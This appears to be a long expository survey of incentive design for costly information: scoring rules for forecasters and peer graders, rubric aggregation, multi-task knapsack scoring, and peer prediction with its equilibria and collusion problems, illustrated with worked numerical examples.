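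Any payment that shrinks as the error grows can be replaced with a cutoff that pays the forecaster the same on average at the precision she already chooses. The cutoff pays more for small errors and less for large ones. Extra precision makes small errors more likely relative to large ones, so it raises her expected payment by more under the cutoff, and she will choose at least as much precision as before.

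The forecaster's effort depends on the width of the window. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 1/λ degrees, and that λ costs her 0.1 per unit. With a window of 0.1 degrees either side, the prize is so hard to win that she makes no effort. A window of 0.15 leads to a standard deviation of 0.25. A window of 0.4 leads to about 0.26, because she can often win without much work. The best window in this example is about 0.21, which gives the lowest standard deviation, also 0.21. The window is then one standard deviation either side, so she wins the prize 68% of the time. If a window chosen this way didn't cover her costs, the buyer would have to widen it until she was just willing to take the job.

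Wu shows that cutoffs are best whatever the cost of precision if and only if the elasticity of the noise distribution never falls once it has passed 1. The elasticity is the percentage by which the density of errors falls when the error grows by one percent. For normal noise, it is z² at z standard deviations. Extra precision makes an error of a given size more likely where the elasticity is below 1 and less likely where it is above 1. The normal, Laplace, logistic and uniform distributions all meet the condition. If it fails, the buyer can sometimes get more precision by paying for a band of larger errors and not for some smaller ones.

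The cutoff works for forecasters with any attitude to risk, because there are only two payments and Wu measures the cost of precision in units of utility. It also remains optimal if the buyer values savings and the forecaster is risk-neutral, provided that a companion condition on the elasticity below 1 holds, as it does for normal noise, but the best window is then narrower. In the temperature example, windows of 0.15 and 0.37 both lead to a standard deviation of 0.25, but the forecaster wins 45% of the time with the narrow window and 86% of the time with the wide one.

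A stronger assumption is that every value of the quantity is equally likely beforehand, so the same window suits every report. Wu extends the result to normal priors, but with an arbitrary prior the best payment would generally depend on the true value. The cutoff also doesn't apply to the coin, because the buyer sees only heads or tails and cannot measure how far a report of 0.7 is from the truth.

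### Effort that takes time

The expert with the coin reports once, after her last flip. A buyer could instead ask a forecaster for reports along the way and base the rewards on their timing. Li and Libgober (2023) ask in *Incentivizing Forecasters to Learn* whether this can induce more work. In their model, the forecaster decides in each period whether to make the effort to search, which sometimes turns up evidence about a yes-or-no event. Nobody else sees whether she searches or what she finds. Her reports and the outcome determine the probability that she receives a prize of fixed value, such as a recommendation.

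An example shows why timing might matter. An analyst looks for red flags in the accounts of a company that has a 50% chance of failing. Each month of searching turns up a flag with probability 0.3 if the company is going to fail and 0.1 if it isn't. After five months without a flag, her belief that it will fail has fallen to 0.22, and a flag in the sixth month would raise it only to 0.46. If the scoring rule is V-shaped with its tip at 0.5, searching in the sixth month doesn't raise her expected payment. Moving the tip to 0.3 would make that search worthwhile. But a search in the first month takes her belief from 0.5 to either 0.75 or 0.44, so the new rule gives no immediate reward for it.

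Li and Libgober prove that one fixed rule with a single final report can induce as much work here as any contract, including one that changes the rule as the months go by, because a flag can only move the analyst's belief in one direction. Lowering the rewards for the increasingly likely outcome strengthens her incentive to search later, but it also reduces what she can gain by continuing, and so weakens her incentive to search now. Raising the reward for finding nothing would be worse, since she could stop searching and later claim that she had found nothing. The same result holds when a blank month tells her nothing, so that her belief never drifts, and also when any evidence she finds settles the question.

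Richer contracts can do better when the evidence is inconclusive and some of it moves the analyst's belief in the same direction as months in which she finds nothing. This would happen if she could also find encouraging signs that fell short of proof. The horizon must also be long enough, because with only two periods a fixed rule always suffices.

Even when a single report is enough, the rule with the largest effort gain at the prior may not be the best, because the best rule has to keep the analyst working at every belief she passes through. It may include middle options that pay something even when the prediction turns out wrong, which the optimal bets for a single act of effort never do. Neyman and colleagues consider only rules with one final report. Because coin flips are inconclusive and push the belief both ways, the rule they find optimal may not be the best contract if the buyer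 can also ask for reports between flips.

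## Reports on many questions at once

A peer grader usually fills in a rubric with several criteria, such as whether a proof has a base case and whether its induction hypothesis is clear. The school must combine the scores on these criteria into one mark for the grader, and its choice of method can change the incentive to work by a factor as large as the number of criteria. The best method depends on whether a single reading of the submission informs every answer or each answer takes separate work, in which case the grader can do some of it and skip the rest.

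### One reading that informs every answer

Suppose the rubric has ten yes-or-no criteria, and a submission is equally likely to meet or miss each one. If the student reads the submission, she has a 1/10 chance, independently for each criterion, of learning for certain whether the submission meets it. She still gives a probability of 0.5 to the criteria she learns nothing about. Her total payment must lie between 0 and 1.

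A separate rule scores each criterion on its own and adds up the scores, or averages them to stay within the limit. With even priors, the best rule for a single criterion is the zero-one rule. The student expects 0.5 on a criterion she has to guess and 1 on a criterion she is sure about, so reading raises her expected score on each criterion, and therefore her expected average, by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. *Aligned Textual Scoring Rules* (2025) defines the separate rule as a weighted average, but any weights that add up to one give the same 0.05 here.

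The max-over-separate rule scores the student on only one criterion, the one on which her reports imply the highest expected score. If reading has made at least one criterion clear, she scores 1. Otherwise she guesses and expects 0.5. The chance that no criterion becomes clear is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the effort gain is 0.5 × 0.65, or about 0.33. That is more than six times the gain from averaging.

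Averaging does badly here because the student typically learns one or two things, and each counts for only a tenth of her mark. If she is sure of one answer, her expected mark is 0.55 instead of 0.5. The max-over-separate rule bases her whole mark on whatever she learned. The two rules would produce equal gains if reading always made all ten criteria clear or none of them.

The max-over-separate rule is proper. A false report can change which criterion the school scores, but only to one on which the reporter expects to do no better. It can also change her report on the scored criterion, but that can't raise her expected score because the rule for that criterion is proper.

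The school can also use a choose-and-report rule, which lets the student name one criterion herself and give a probability for it alone. She reports two things instead of ten, and the staff need to establish the truth only about the criterion she names. If the staff instead checked one criterion at random, her expected pay would be the same as under averaging, and her incentive would still be a weak 0.05.

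For yes-or-no criteria, the two versions are equivalent. They can differ when the criterion is a numerical mark and the student reports only the mark she expects. Her expected score under the quadratic rule then also depends on how uncertain she is, which her report doesn't show. So the school can't work out which criterion gives her the highest expected score, but she can still choose it herself.

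### Symmetric and asymmetric criteria

The max-over-separate rule comes from the same work by Li and colleagues as the V-shaped rule. With two criteria, G is a surface above a square of possible beliefs. At each point, the rule takes the higher of two V's, so the surface is an upside-down pyramid with its tip at the prior.

If the distribution of posteriors is symmetric about the centre of the square, meaning that each pair of posteriors is as likely as its mirror image through the centre, no proper rule with payments between 0 and 1 has a larger effort gain than the pyramid. The proof considers each line through the centre separately. Along such a line, the problem is the same as for a single question with an even prior, where the best curve is a V that rises by 0.5 from the tip to either end. The pyramid consists of exactly these V's and stays within the payment limits. The same argument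 works for any number of criteria, so 0.33 is the largest possible gain in the ten-criterion example.

When the distribution isn't symmetric, the best max-over-separate rule still achieves at least one eighth of the optimal gain, even if the criteria are correlated. The proof first enlarges the set of possible outcomes until it is symmetric about the prior, losing at most a factor of four. It then mixes the distribution of posteriors equally with its mirror image, losing at most another factor of two. The actual loss may be much smaller than this bound.

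Averaging has no such guarantee. With n criteria that each have a 1/n chance of becoming clear, averaging gives a gain of 1/(2n), while the max-over-separate rule always gives more than 0.31. With 100 criteria, the gains are 0.005 and 0.317. If the school averages the V-shaped rules that the max-over-separate rule uses, it keeps at least 1/n of that rule's gain, because the largest of n gains is never more than their sum.

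When the priors differ between criteria, the school has to adjust the payments so that a student who has not read the submission expects the same score on every criterion. Otherwise she could gain by choosing the criterion that pays best without any work. Suppose 80% of submissions meet a criterion. A bet on "fail" pays 1 if the submission fails and 0.375 if it passes, and a bet on "pass" pays 0.625 if it passes and nothing if it fails. Either bet has an expected payment of 0.5 for a student who has not read the submission.

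As with a single criterion, these payments reward students for spotting rare mistakes. Suppose a share m of submissions, at least one half, meets a criterion, and a student believes that this submission meets it with a lower probability r. Her expected score on the criterion is 0.5 + (m − r)/(2m). If reading leaves her 60% sure of each of two mistakes, one found in 20% of submissions and the other in 5%, she expects 0.75 on the common mistake and 0.79 on the rare one, so the school scores her on the rare one. If she is certain that a submission meets a criterion that 95% of submissions meet, she expects only about 0.53.

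The school again needs only the pass rates, and rough estimates are enough. If each estimated rate is within ε of the true one, the effort gain falls by at most 3ε. The estimates can come from earlier students' reports, even if those students differed in skill, because honest reports average to the true rate however much each student learned.

### Choosing which tasks to pay for

Homework problems are different, because working on one doesn't answer another. *Optimal Scoring Rules for Multi-dimensional Effort* (Hartline, Shan and colleagues, 2023) gives each task a value to the teacher, a cost to the student, and a probability that the work reveals the answer. Otherwise, the student learns nothing. Each answer is yes or no, with an even prior. The teacher wants the student to work on the most valuable possible set of tasks, but the total score must lie between 0 and 1, in the same units as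 the costs. The paper also applies the model to buyers who pay a contractor to collect costly data and train an algorithm on it.

If a teacher could watch a student work, she would pay 1 for finishing a chosen set of tasks and nothing otherwise. She would choose the most valuable set whose total cost to the student is at most 1. This is the classic knapsack problem of filling a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable items. But the teacher sees only the answers, and an idle student can guess. Hartline and colleagues call the resulting design task the knapsack scoring problem.

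For a single task that costs c and reveals the answer with probability p, the rule with the smallest top payment pays 2c/p for a correct answer, c/p for "I don't know" and nothing for a wrong answer. If a task costs 0.1 and reveals the answer half the time, the top payment must be at least 0.4. With a budget of 1, a teacher who adds up separate scores can therefore pay for only two such tasks, while she could pay for ten if she could observe the work.

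Scoring the tasks jointly can do much better than adding up separate scores. Suppose there are ten tasks, each costs 0.09, and work always reveals the answer. Separate scoring needs a top payment of 0.18 per task, so a budget of 1 covers only five tasks. If the teacher instead pays 1 only when all ten answers are right, a student who does all the work earns 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 after costs. If she skips one task and guesses its answer, she expects to lose 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31. If she guesses every answer, she expects to earn about 0.001, so she does best by doing all ten tasks.

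Finding the best combination of tasks and scoring rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. Hartline and colleagues therefore look for simple rules that provably come within a constant factor of the best.

### Truncated sums

A truncated separate rule adds up a score for each task, shifts the total, and cuts it off at the floor and the ceiling. It works well when there are many tasks and each has a low cost relative to its chance of success.

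Suppose a teacher scores a student from 0 to 1 and has a thousand quick checks to offer. Each check takes effort worth 0.001 points and reveals its answer one time in ten. Scoring the checks separately requires up to 0.02 points for each, so it can motivate the student to do only 50. A truncated rule can motivate 300. It starts the student at 0.5, adds slightly more than 0.01 for each correct answer, subtracts the same amount for each wrong one, and leaves the score unchanged for each "I don't know". A student who does all 300 checks learns about 30 answers and scores about 0.8. She has less than a one in a thousand chance of learning the 50 answers that would take her to the maximum, so each further check is still worth the effort. Separate scoring can include fewer checks because its total must stay between 0 and 1 even if she gets every answer right or every answer wrong, which almost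 never happens.

Cutting off the total at a floor and a ceiling gives an honest student no reason to guess, even though the floor limits what she can lose. She starts halfway between the two and can only move up, so the ceiling is always at least as close as the floor. If she guesses, she therefore loses at least as much from the ceiling as she gains from the floor.

In the general version, Hartline and colleagues set the reward for each task to 9/8 of the minimum. They show that the total leaves room for another reward at least 8/9 of the time, so the expected reward still makes up for the student's effort. With a ceiling of 11, this rule gets the teacher at least as much value as she could get with a ceiling of 1 if she could watch the student.

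### Thresholds

When success is rare and each task needs a large reward, a student reaches the ceiling after one or two correct answers, and the truncated sum stops working. A threshold rule suits these tasks better. The teacher names a set of tasks and a threshold η. Any wrong answer reduces the score to 0. A student with no wrong answers scores 1 if she has at least η correct ones. If she has only k, she scores 1/2^(η−k), the probability of guessing the missing answers correctly, so she gains nothing by guessing instead of admitting that she doesn't know. The payment for ten right answers out of ten in the earlier example is a threshold rule with η = 10.

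With a threshold of one, a single correct answer earns the full score, and "I don't know" on every task earns 0.5. For a student who is either certain or completely unsure about each answer, this rule is the same as the max-over-separate rule.

Suppose ten tasks each cost 0.015 and have a 5% chance of success. One task alone needs a top payment of 0.6, so separate scoring can pay for only one. Under a threshold of one, the tenth task helps the student only if the other nine have revealed nothing, which happens with probability 0.63. It therefore adds 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.63 = 0.0158 to her expected reward, which is more than it costs, so she does it. An eleventh task would add slightly less than 0.015, so she would not do it.

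The limiting resource here is the total chance of success, because a student who already has one answer gains nothing from another. The teacher should therefore choose tasks with a high value relative to their chance of success. For a truncated sum, she should instead choose tasks with a high value relative to their cost.

### How close the better rule comes

Hartline and colleagues prove that the better of a truncated separate rule and a threshold rule always achieves at least 1/1091 of the optimal value. The proof divides the tasks into four groups according to their costs and chances of success:

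| Tasks | Rule | Share of the group's best value |
|---|---|---|
| Top payment needed for one task is below 1/11 | Truncated sum | 1/11 |
| Top payment at least 15/16, chance of success at least 1/4 | The single most valuable task | 1/8 |
| Top payment at least 15/16, chance of success below 1/4 | Threshold of one | 1/16 |
| Top payment between 1/11 and 15/16 | Threshold of one | 1/1056 |

The optimal value for all the tasks cannot exceed the sum of the best values for the four groups. It is therefore at most 11 + 8 + 16 + 1056 = 1091 times what the teacher gets by applying the right rule to the right group. Almost all of this number comes from one crude estimate in the last group, so it is a poor guide to the loss in a typical class. The result is useful because the same bound holds for any number of tasks, whatever their values and costs.

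A student may also work through the tasks one at a time and decide after each whether to continue. In the example with ten tasks and a 5% chance of success, she stops as soon as she has one certain answer. Until then, the next task is worth 0.025 to her, more than its cost of 0.015. She does about eight of the ten tasks on average. Hartline and colleagues prove a bound of 561 for students who work this way. For tasks with a small chance of success, they keep the total chance across the chosen set at or below 0.55, so the student finishes the set at least 45% of the time. They assume only that she doesn't stop while the next task would by itself be worth its cost, not that she plans optimally, which may be too hard to compute.

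The results for both kinds of student depend on the assumption that work either reveals the answer or reveals nothing. The rater in the running example, whose belief moves from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2, violates this assumption. Hartline and colleagues show how much this matters by comparing two versions of a task that costs 0.0025. In one, work reveals the answer with probability 0.01. In the other, it always moves the student's belief to 0.505 or 0.495. The effort gain on a single task is 0.005 in both versions. But a threshold rule can motivate work on 69 tasks of the first kind, while their upper bound implies that no rule with payments between 0 and 1 can motivate work on more than four of the second. Answers based on such faint evidence look almost the same as answers that an idle student makes up. How to pay for many faint judgments at once remains an open problem.

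### Does scoring one question lead students to ignore the rest?

If a single reading informs every answer, the max-over-separate rule generally gives students a reason to consider the whole rubric, because they cannot know in advance which criterion will become clear. A student who considered only five of the ten criteria would reduce her chance of finding a clear answer from 65% to 41%.

Her reports are a bigger problem because only one of them affects her pay. She has little reason to be careful with the others, and a choose-and-report rule doesn't collect them at all. As with the V-shaped rule, the school can mix in a small share of a strictly proper rule, in this case the average of ten quadratic scores. A 10% share reduces the effort gain only from 0.33 to 0.30, but a student who is certain about an unscored criterion loses only 0.0025 by reporting 0.5.

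The objection is stronger when each criterion needs its own check. If a check costs 0.03 and has a 1/10 chance of success, a student who plans her checks in advance makes only five of the ten under the max-over-separate rule. Under averaging she makes none, because it pays only 0.005 per check. The ranking reverses when there are many checks and each costs little. With fifty criteria and a cost of 0.0005 per check, she makes all fifty under averaging but only 44 under the max-over-separate rule.

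An easy question can also remove the incentive to read under the max-over-separate rule. Suppose a student can judge one of the ten criteria at a glance, such as whether the submission has a title. She already expects the full score, so reading the submission gains her nothing. Under averaging, reading it would still gain her 0.045. The school can avoid this by keeping such criteria out of the set from which the rule chooses.

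*ElicitationGPT* (2024) describes the choice as a tradeoff, in which max-over-separate gives better incentives and averaging is less noisy. It combines the two in a hierarchy that takes the maximum within groups of criteria and then averages across the groups. In the ten-criterion example with zero-one scores, the options compare as follows:

| Grouping of the ten criteria | Effort gain from reading | Standard deviation of a guesser's score |
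|---|---|---|
| One group of ten | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Two groups of five | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Five groups of two | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Ten separate criteria | 0.05 | 0.16 |

When a student grades several submissions, the natural groups are the submissions, because reading each one is a single task. But averaging scores across submissions divides the incentive among them. If she grades five and the maximum total score is still 1, reading each one raises her expected score by only about 0.065.

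## Peer prediction: paying one report against another

All the payments so far depend on the buyer eventually learning the truth. A buyer who hires a restaurant critic or a journal referee may never learn it, or may learn it too late to pay anyone. The buyer can still ask two people about the same item and pay each by scoring their report against the other's.

The obvious scheme, paying both raters when they agree, fails when one answer is much more common than the other. Suppose a product is equally likely to be of high or low quality, and a high-quality product satisfies 85% of its buyers and a low-quality one 45%. A dissatisfied buyer suspects low quality, but she still expects the next buyer to be satisfied with probability 0.54. If she earns money only for matching the next report, she will claim to be satisfied. The example comes from *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick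 and Zeckhauser, 2004), which *Management Science* published in 2005 and which introduced the term "peer prediction".

### From a report to a forecast

Miller and colleagues ask the rater only what she saw. The designer works out what that signal implies about the report of another rater, her peer, and treats the result as her forecast. Once the peer has reported, a strictly proper scoring rule pays the first rater for the forecast. In the product example, a report of "dissatisfied" becomes a forecast that the peer will be satisfied with probability 0.54, and a report of "satisfied" raises that probability to 0.71. Under the logarithmic rule, a dissatisfied buyer expects a score of −0.69 if she reports honestly and −0.75 if she lies.

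The scoring rule corrects the flaw in paying for agreement by paying more for a match on the rarer answer. If the peer reports "dissatisfied", reporting "dissatisfied" pays 0.46 more than reporting "satisfied". If the peer reports "satisfied", reporting "dissatisfied" pays only 0.27 less. A dissatisfied buyer therefore does better by reporting "dissatisfied", even though the peer is more likely to report "satisfied".

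If the peer reports honestly, the rater does best to report honestly too, for the same reason as before, with the peer's report in place of the truth. The forecast that the designer attaches to her true signal is her own belief about the peer's report, so reporting that signal maximizes her expected payment. She doesn't need to calculate the forecast herself if she trusts the designer's calculation. Because the argument assumes an honest peer, it proves only that honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium.

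### Two raters and one item

The two-rater example adds a second rater to the running example. Each rater can look at the item at an effort cost of 0.1 and is then right with probability 0.8, independently of the other. A rater who sees "good" believes that the item is good with probability 0.8, so she expects her peer to see "good" with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. That probability is 0.32 if she sees "bad" and 0.5 if she doesn't look.

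The quadratic rule turns these forecasts into a payment of 0.8976 if the two reports agree and 0.5376 if they differ. A rater who looks expects 0.7824 if she reports honestly and 0.6528 if she lies. A rater who reports "good" or "bad" without looking expects 0.7176. The effort gain is therefore about 0.065, which is less than the cost of looking.

Miller and colleagues fix this by scaling the payments. Multiplying them by 1.54 raises the effort gain to 0.1. The payments are then 1.385 for agreement and 0.830 for disagreement, and the expected cost is 1.207 per rater. Subtracting 0.830 from both payments reduces the expected cost to 0.378 without changing any incentives.

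### What the designer has to know

The method requires each signal to lead the rater to a different belief about her peer's report, a condition Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. Suppose everyone knows that the item is good. Each rater still sees "good" with probability 0.8, but what one sees no longer helps to predict what the other will see. Both possible reports then lead to the same forecast of 0.8 and earn the same payment, so neither rater has a reason to look at the item or report honestly. If the designer paid for agreement instead, both would always report "good".

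Koren (2026), in *Theorist Toolbox*, describes a grading scheme that failed in this way. A language model had drafted it to reward honest grades, but it scored each grader with a statistic that was independent of that grader's own signal. Under such a scheme, a grader who always gives the same report does at least as well as an honest one.

Miller and colleagues prove that signals lack stochastic relevance only when the probabilities happen to balance exactly. But even when signals are relevant, a weak correlation makes the payments very large. If each rater were right only 55% of the time, two honest raters would agree 50.5% of the time, and a guesser would agree with an honest peer 50% of the time. Covering an effort cost of 0.1 would then take a payment of 20 for each agreement. Correlation can also disappear when the raters don't experience the same thing, for example because a seller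 treats some customers better than others.

The designer also has to have the same prior as the raters. Suppose the designer in the two-rater example believes half the items are good, but the raters know that 90% of this batch are. A rater who sees "bad" then thinks the item is good with probability 0.69 and her peer will report "good" with probability 0.62. The payments still reward both kinds of agreement equally, so she reports "good" whatever she sees.

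Miller and colleagues suggest letting raters state such private knowledge separately, preferably before they see the item, so that the designer can make the forecast from the right prior. This works for beliefs the designer thinks to ask about, but an economist on an interdisciplinary panel may also have a private sense of how the computer scientists will judge a proposal. If the form asks only for her own opinion, she can gain by shading it towards theirs. Jurca and Faltings, in *Robust Incentive-Compatible Feedback Payments*, instead look for the cheapest payments that are also somewhat robust. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, count the need to know the prior among the main reasons few people use peer prediction in practice, and later designs try to remove that requirement.

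### The cheapest payments

With two possible reports, any such scheme is a table of four payments, one for each combination of the rater's report and her peer's. A scoring rule is one way to set these payments. Jurca and Faltings (2006), in *Minimum Payments that Reward Honest Reputation Feedback*, set them with a linear program that minimizes the expected cost. The expected payment for an honest report must exceed that for any lie by a margin chosen to offset what the rater could gain elsewhere by lying, and it must also cover the cost of submitting the report. No payment may be negative.

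The program omits Miller and colleagues' condition that looking must be worth more than guessing, but the margins can stand in for it. A rater who always reports "good" without looking gives the wrong report only when she would have seen "bad". In the two-rater example that happens half the time, so a margin of 0.2 makes looking worth 0.1 more than always reporting "good".

Write t(g, b) for the payment to a rater who reports "good" when her peer reports "bad", and likewise for the other combinations. Two honest raters both report "good" with probability 0.34 and both report "bad" with probability 0.34, and each kind of disagreement has probability 0.16. The program is then:

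minimize 0.34 t(g, g) + 0.16 t(g, b) + 0.16 t(b, g) + 0.34 t(b, b)

subject to

0.34 t(b, b) − 0.34 t(g, b) + 0.16 t(b, g) − 0.16 t(g, g) ≥ 0.1

0.34 t(g, g) − 0.34 t(b, g) + 0.16 t(g, b) − 0.16 t(b, b) ≥ 0.1

with all four payments at or above zero. The first constraint makes looking and reporting honestly better by 0.1 than always reporting "good", and the second does the same for always reporting "bad". Together they also make honesty better than lying for a rater who has looked.

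Adding the two constraints gives

0.18 [t(g, g) + t(b, b)] − 0.18 [t(g, b) + t(b, g)] ≥ 0.2

Payments for disagreement make this harder to satisfy, so the best table has none. The two payments for agreement must add up to at least 1.111, so the expected cost is at least 0.34 × 1.111 = 0.378. Paying 0.556 for either kind of agreement achieves this minimum. The quadratic rule gave the same payments after scaling and subtraction, so the search can't improve on it in this symmetric example.

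The buyer pays 0.378 on average for effort that costs the rater 0.1. The extra 0.278 is what the rater could expect to earn by guessing if her peer looked, and the buyer cannot avoid paying it without charging raters who disagree. If the buyer could charge them, paying 0.278 for agreement and collecting 0.278 for disagreement would cut the expected cost to 0.1.

When one signal is more common, the payments for the two kinds of agreement differ. If everyone knows that 90% of the items are good, the cheapest table pays 0.80 when both raters report "good" and 2.28 when both report "bad", and the expected cost rises to 0.69. The ratio of the payments matches the odds of seeing "good" (0.74 to 0.26), so a guesser expects the same payment from either answer, as with the optimal bets in peer grading. Jurca and Faltings point out that the payments needed for a given margin also grow as a review site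 accumulates reports about a product, because each new signal changes beliefs less. The gain from lying shrinks, since one more false report hardly affects the product's reputation, but the effort of looking stays the same. They advise the site to stop collecting reports once the public belief is precise enough.

### What the search saves

The savings appear in asymmetric cases. In Jurca and Faltings's example, a customer hires a plumber who is good with probability 0.8. A good plumber does satisfactory work 90% of the time and a bad one 20% of the time. The customer could gain 0.06, as a fraction of the plumber's fee, by reporting good work as bad, and 0.02 by reporting bad work as good. Submitting a report costs her 0.01. The first four rows of the table show the payments they calculated, and the last row shows a further adjustment to the quadratic rule.

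| Payment rule | Both report "high" | Only the rater reports "high" | Only the peer reports "high" | Both report "low" | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | 0.086 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Spherical | 0.20 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Quadratic | 0.23 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Logarithmic | 0.27 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Quadratic, lowered separately for each peer report | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

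(The spherical rule is another strictly proper rule. The paper's text attaches the program's payment of 0.10 to a disagreement, but only the version above satisfies the constraints.)

Jurca and Faltings report that scoring rules cost two to three times as much as the linear program, both in the plumber example and on average over 2,000 randomly generated settings. Much of the difference in the example arises because they added a single constant to all four of the scoring rule's payments to make the lowest one zero. But a rater cannot influence her peer's report, so the designer can subtract a different amount for each peer report without changing her incentives. The quadratic rule then costs about 0.09. The linear program saves the rest because it can set a smaller margin for the less tempting lie. If the simulations also used a single constant, they probably overstate how much a careful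 user of scoring rules would save by switching to the linear program.

The program is still useful because the designer can change what it optimizes. If the gains from lying are unknown, the program can find the largest margin by which honesty beats lying within a fixed budget. In the plumber example, a budget of 0.07 gives honesty a margin of 0.047 over either lie. In 2006, an ordinary laptop solved the program for 16 possible signals in about half a second.

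### Comparing with several peers

Jurca and Faltings also prove that the minimum cost never rises when the designer compares each report with more peers. In their simulations, most of the saving came from the second and third peers. The saving was about 25% with two possible signals but only 4% with eight.

In Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, the cheapest payments for yes-or-no signals have a closed form, which pays a rater only if her report matches those of all her peers. In the two-rater example extended to more raters, it gives:

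| Compared with | Payment for a full match | Expected cost per rater |
|---|---|---|
| One peer | 0.556 | 0.378 |
| Two peers | 0.556 | 0.289 |
| Three peers | 0.661 | 0.272 |
| The truth | 0.333 | 0.267 |

A second peer makes guessing less profitable. A guesser matches one honest peer half the time but two only 34% of the time, while a rater who looks matches both 52% of the time. With three peers, the buyer pays only 2% more than if the truth were known. The buyer saves the most when they wanted several opinions anyway. Each report costs 0.289 with two peers, so hiring a third rater only to check the other two would raise the total bill from 0.756 to 0.867.

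Paying raters only when they all agree is a threshold payment, and thresholds can also help when raters answer many questions. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) compares payments proportional to a rater's score with a prize for passing a threshold. Its scores are designed to keep honesty optimal under such a prize. The threshold's advantage grows with the effort the buyer wants, because harder work makes the scores more accurate.

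### When nobody looks

Suppose both raters in the two-rater example report "good" without looking. They always agree, so each earns 0.556 and has no effort cost. Two honest raters each earn 0.378 on average, or 0.278 after the cost of looking, which is exactly half as much. A rater whose peer always reports "good" earns nothing if she switches to "bad", and looking would cost her 0.1 without raising her pay. Both raters always reporting "good" is therefore an uninformative equilibrium, and so is both always reporting "bad".

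Jurca and Faltings show that every payment rule that uses one peer's report to make honesty optimal for yes-or-no signals has both of these equilibria, and that at least one of them pays more than honesty. To make honesty strictly optimal, the rule must pay more for matching the peer than for not matching, whichever report the peer gives. An honest rater sometimes fails to match, so she expects less than the average of the two matching payments, weighted by how often the peer gives each report. Raters who all give the report with the larger matching payment receive that payment every time, and it is at least as high as the average. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) likewise describes truth-telling as typically not the best-paid equilibrium of peer prediction.

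The cheaper payments make it more tempting for raters to all report "good." With three peers, raters who do this earn 0.661 each, nearly four times the 0.172 that honest raters keep after the cost of looking.

To limit collusion, Miller and colleagues suggest choosing each rater's peer at random after all the reports are in, checking for suspicious patterns, and sometimes paying an outside expert to evaluate the item. Random matching makes it harder for a small group to coordinate, but it doesn't prevent a habit of always reporting "good", which works with any peer who shares it. They also point out that if the raters fund one another's payments, so that the total is always zero, they cannot all gain from colluding. That is true of the payments, but if none of the raters look, each still saves 0.1 in effort, so they would all be better off.

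Honest reporting remains an equilibrium in all these cases, but the payments give raters no reason to expect honesty from one another, and they reward everyone for settling on the same answer. With a single item and yes-or-no signals, Jurca and Faltings find that the designer needs at least four raters, and must pay more, to rule out an equilibrium in which everyone gives the same answer regardless of their signals.

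## Making truthful reporting the best-paid equilibrium

If the buyer in the two-rater example pays 1 for agreement and nothing for disagreement, honesty is an equilibrium in which each rater earns 0.68 on average, or 0.58 after the cost of looking. But two raters who always report "good" earn 1 each. Researchers have therefore looked for payments that do more than make honesty an equilibrium, and they use "truthful" for several different requirements.

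### Five meanings of "truthful"

A strategy profile is a list of strategies, one for each rater, whether or not it is an equilibrium.

| Requirement | Definition | Paying 1 for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict equilibrium | If the others are honest, each rater earns strictly more by honesty than by anything else | Holds: honesty earns 0.68, guessing 0.5, reporting the opposite 0.32 |
| Best-paid equilibrium | Honesty is an equilibrium and pays strictly more than every other equilibrium | Fails: always "good" earns 1 |
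| Informed truthful | No strategy profile pays more than honesty, and every effortless one pays strictly less | Fails for the same reason |
| Strongly truthful | Honesty pays strictly more than every other strategy profile, except relabelings of the signals, which may tie | Fails for the same reason |
| Dominant strategy | Honesty is best for each rater whatever the others do | Fails: if the peer always says "good", a rater who saw "bad" earns 1 by lying and 0 by honesty |

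Kong and Schoenebeck, for instance, call a scheme truthful if honesty is a strict equilibrium, and "focal" if it is also the best-paid one.

If a rater's payment depends only on her own report and her peer's, honesty can be a dominant strategy only when her own report doesn't affect the payment. If the peer always says "good", what the rater saw doesn't change what either report would earn her, so honesty can be best for her after both signals only if both reports pay the same. The same holds if the peer always says "bad".

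With a single item, informed and strong truthfulness are also impossible if raters can agree beforehand on what each will report. The total pay of honest raters is an average over the patterns of reports their signals might produce, so at least one pattern pays that average or more, and the raters can report it without looking at the item. Schemes that compare reports across many items avoid this problem under the assumption that raters treat every item alike. With one item, the buyer can only try to make the profitable patterns unstable, or make sure that the stable ones pay less than honesty.

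### Finding every equilibrium

Kong and colleagues study raters who each see one of two signals, share a prior that the buyer also knows, and receive a peer prediction payment based on a randomly chosen peer's report. Once the buyer has chosen a scoring rule, a rater's expected payments for reporting "good" and for reporting "bad" are two straight lines when plotted against the probability that her peer says "good". The lines cross at a break-even probability. She reports "good" if she thinks her peer's probability of saying "good" is above that point, and "bad" if she thinks it is below.

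In an equilibrium, each rater must either prefer her report or be exactly at break-even, where she is willing to randomize. Kong and colleagues prove that all raters then use the same strategy and that there are between seven and nine equilibria. The two-rater example, where the break-even probability is 0.5, has nine:

| What both raters do | Average pay |
|---|---|
| Always "good" or always "bad" (two equilibria) | 1 |
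| Report honestly | 0.68 |
| Report the opposite of what they saw | 0.68 |
| Report one signal honestly and misreport the other 26% of the time (two equilibria) | 0.63 |
| The same two strategies with "good" and "bad" swapped (two equilibria) | 0.63 |
| Report at random | 0.5 |

This assumes that signals are free. If looking costs 0.1, raters in the partly honest equilibria sometimes skip looking. In one, each rater looks 88% of the time and otherwise says "good". She keeps 0.56 after costs, slightly less than the 0.58 she would keep if both raters were honest.

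### Widening the gap between honesty and its rivals

Reporting the opposite signal earns the same as honest reporting in this example because the two signals are equally common, so Kong and colleagues leave that case out. Suppose instead that everyone knows 90% of the items are good, and each rater is still right 80% of the time. A rater then sees "good" with probability 0.74. Her peer says "good" with probability 0.78 if she saw "good" and 0.62 if she saw "bad".

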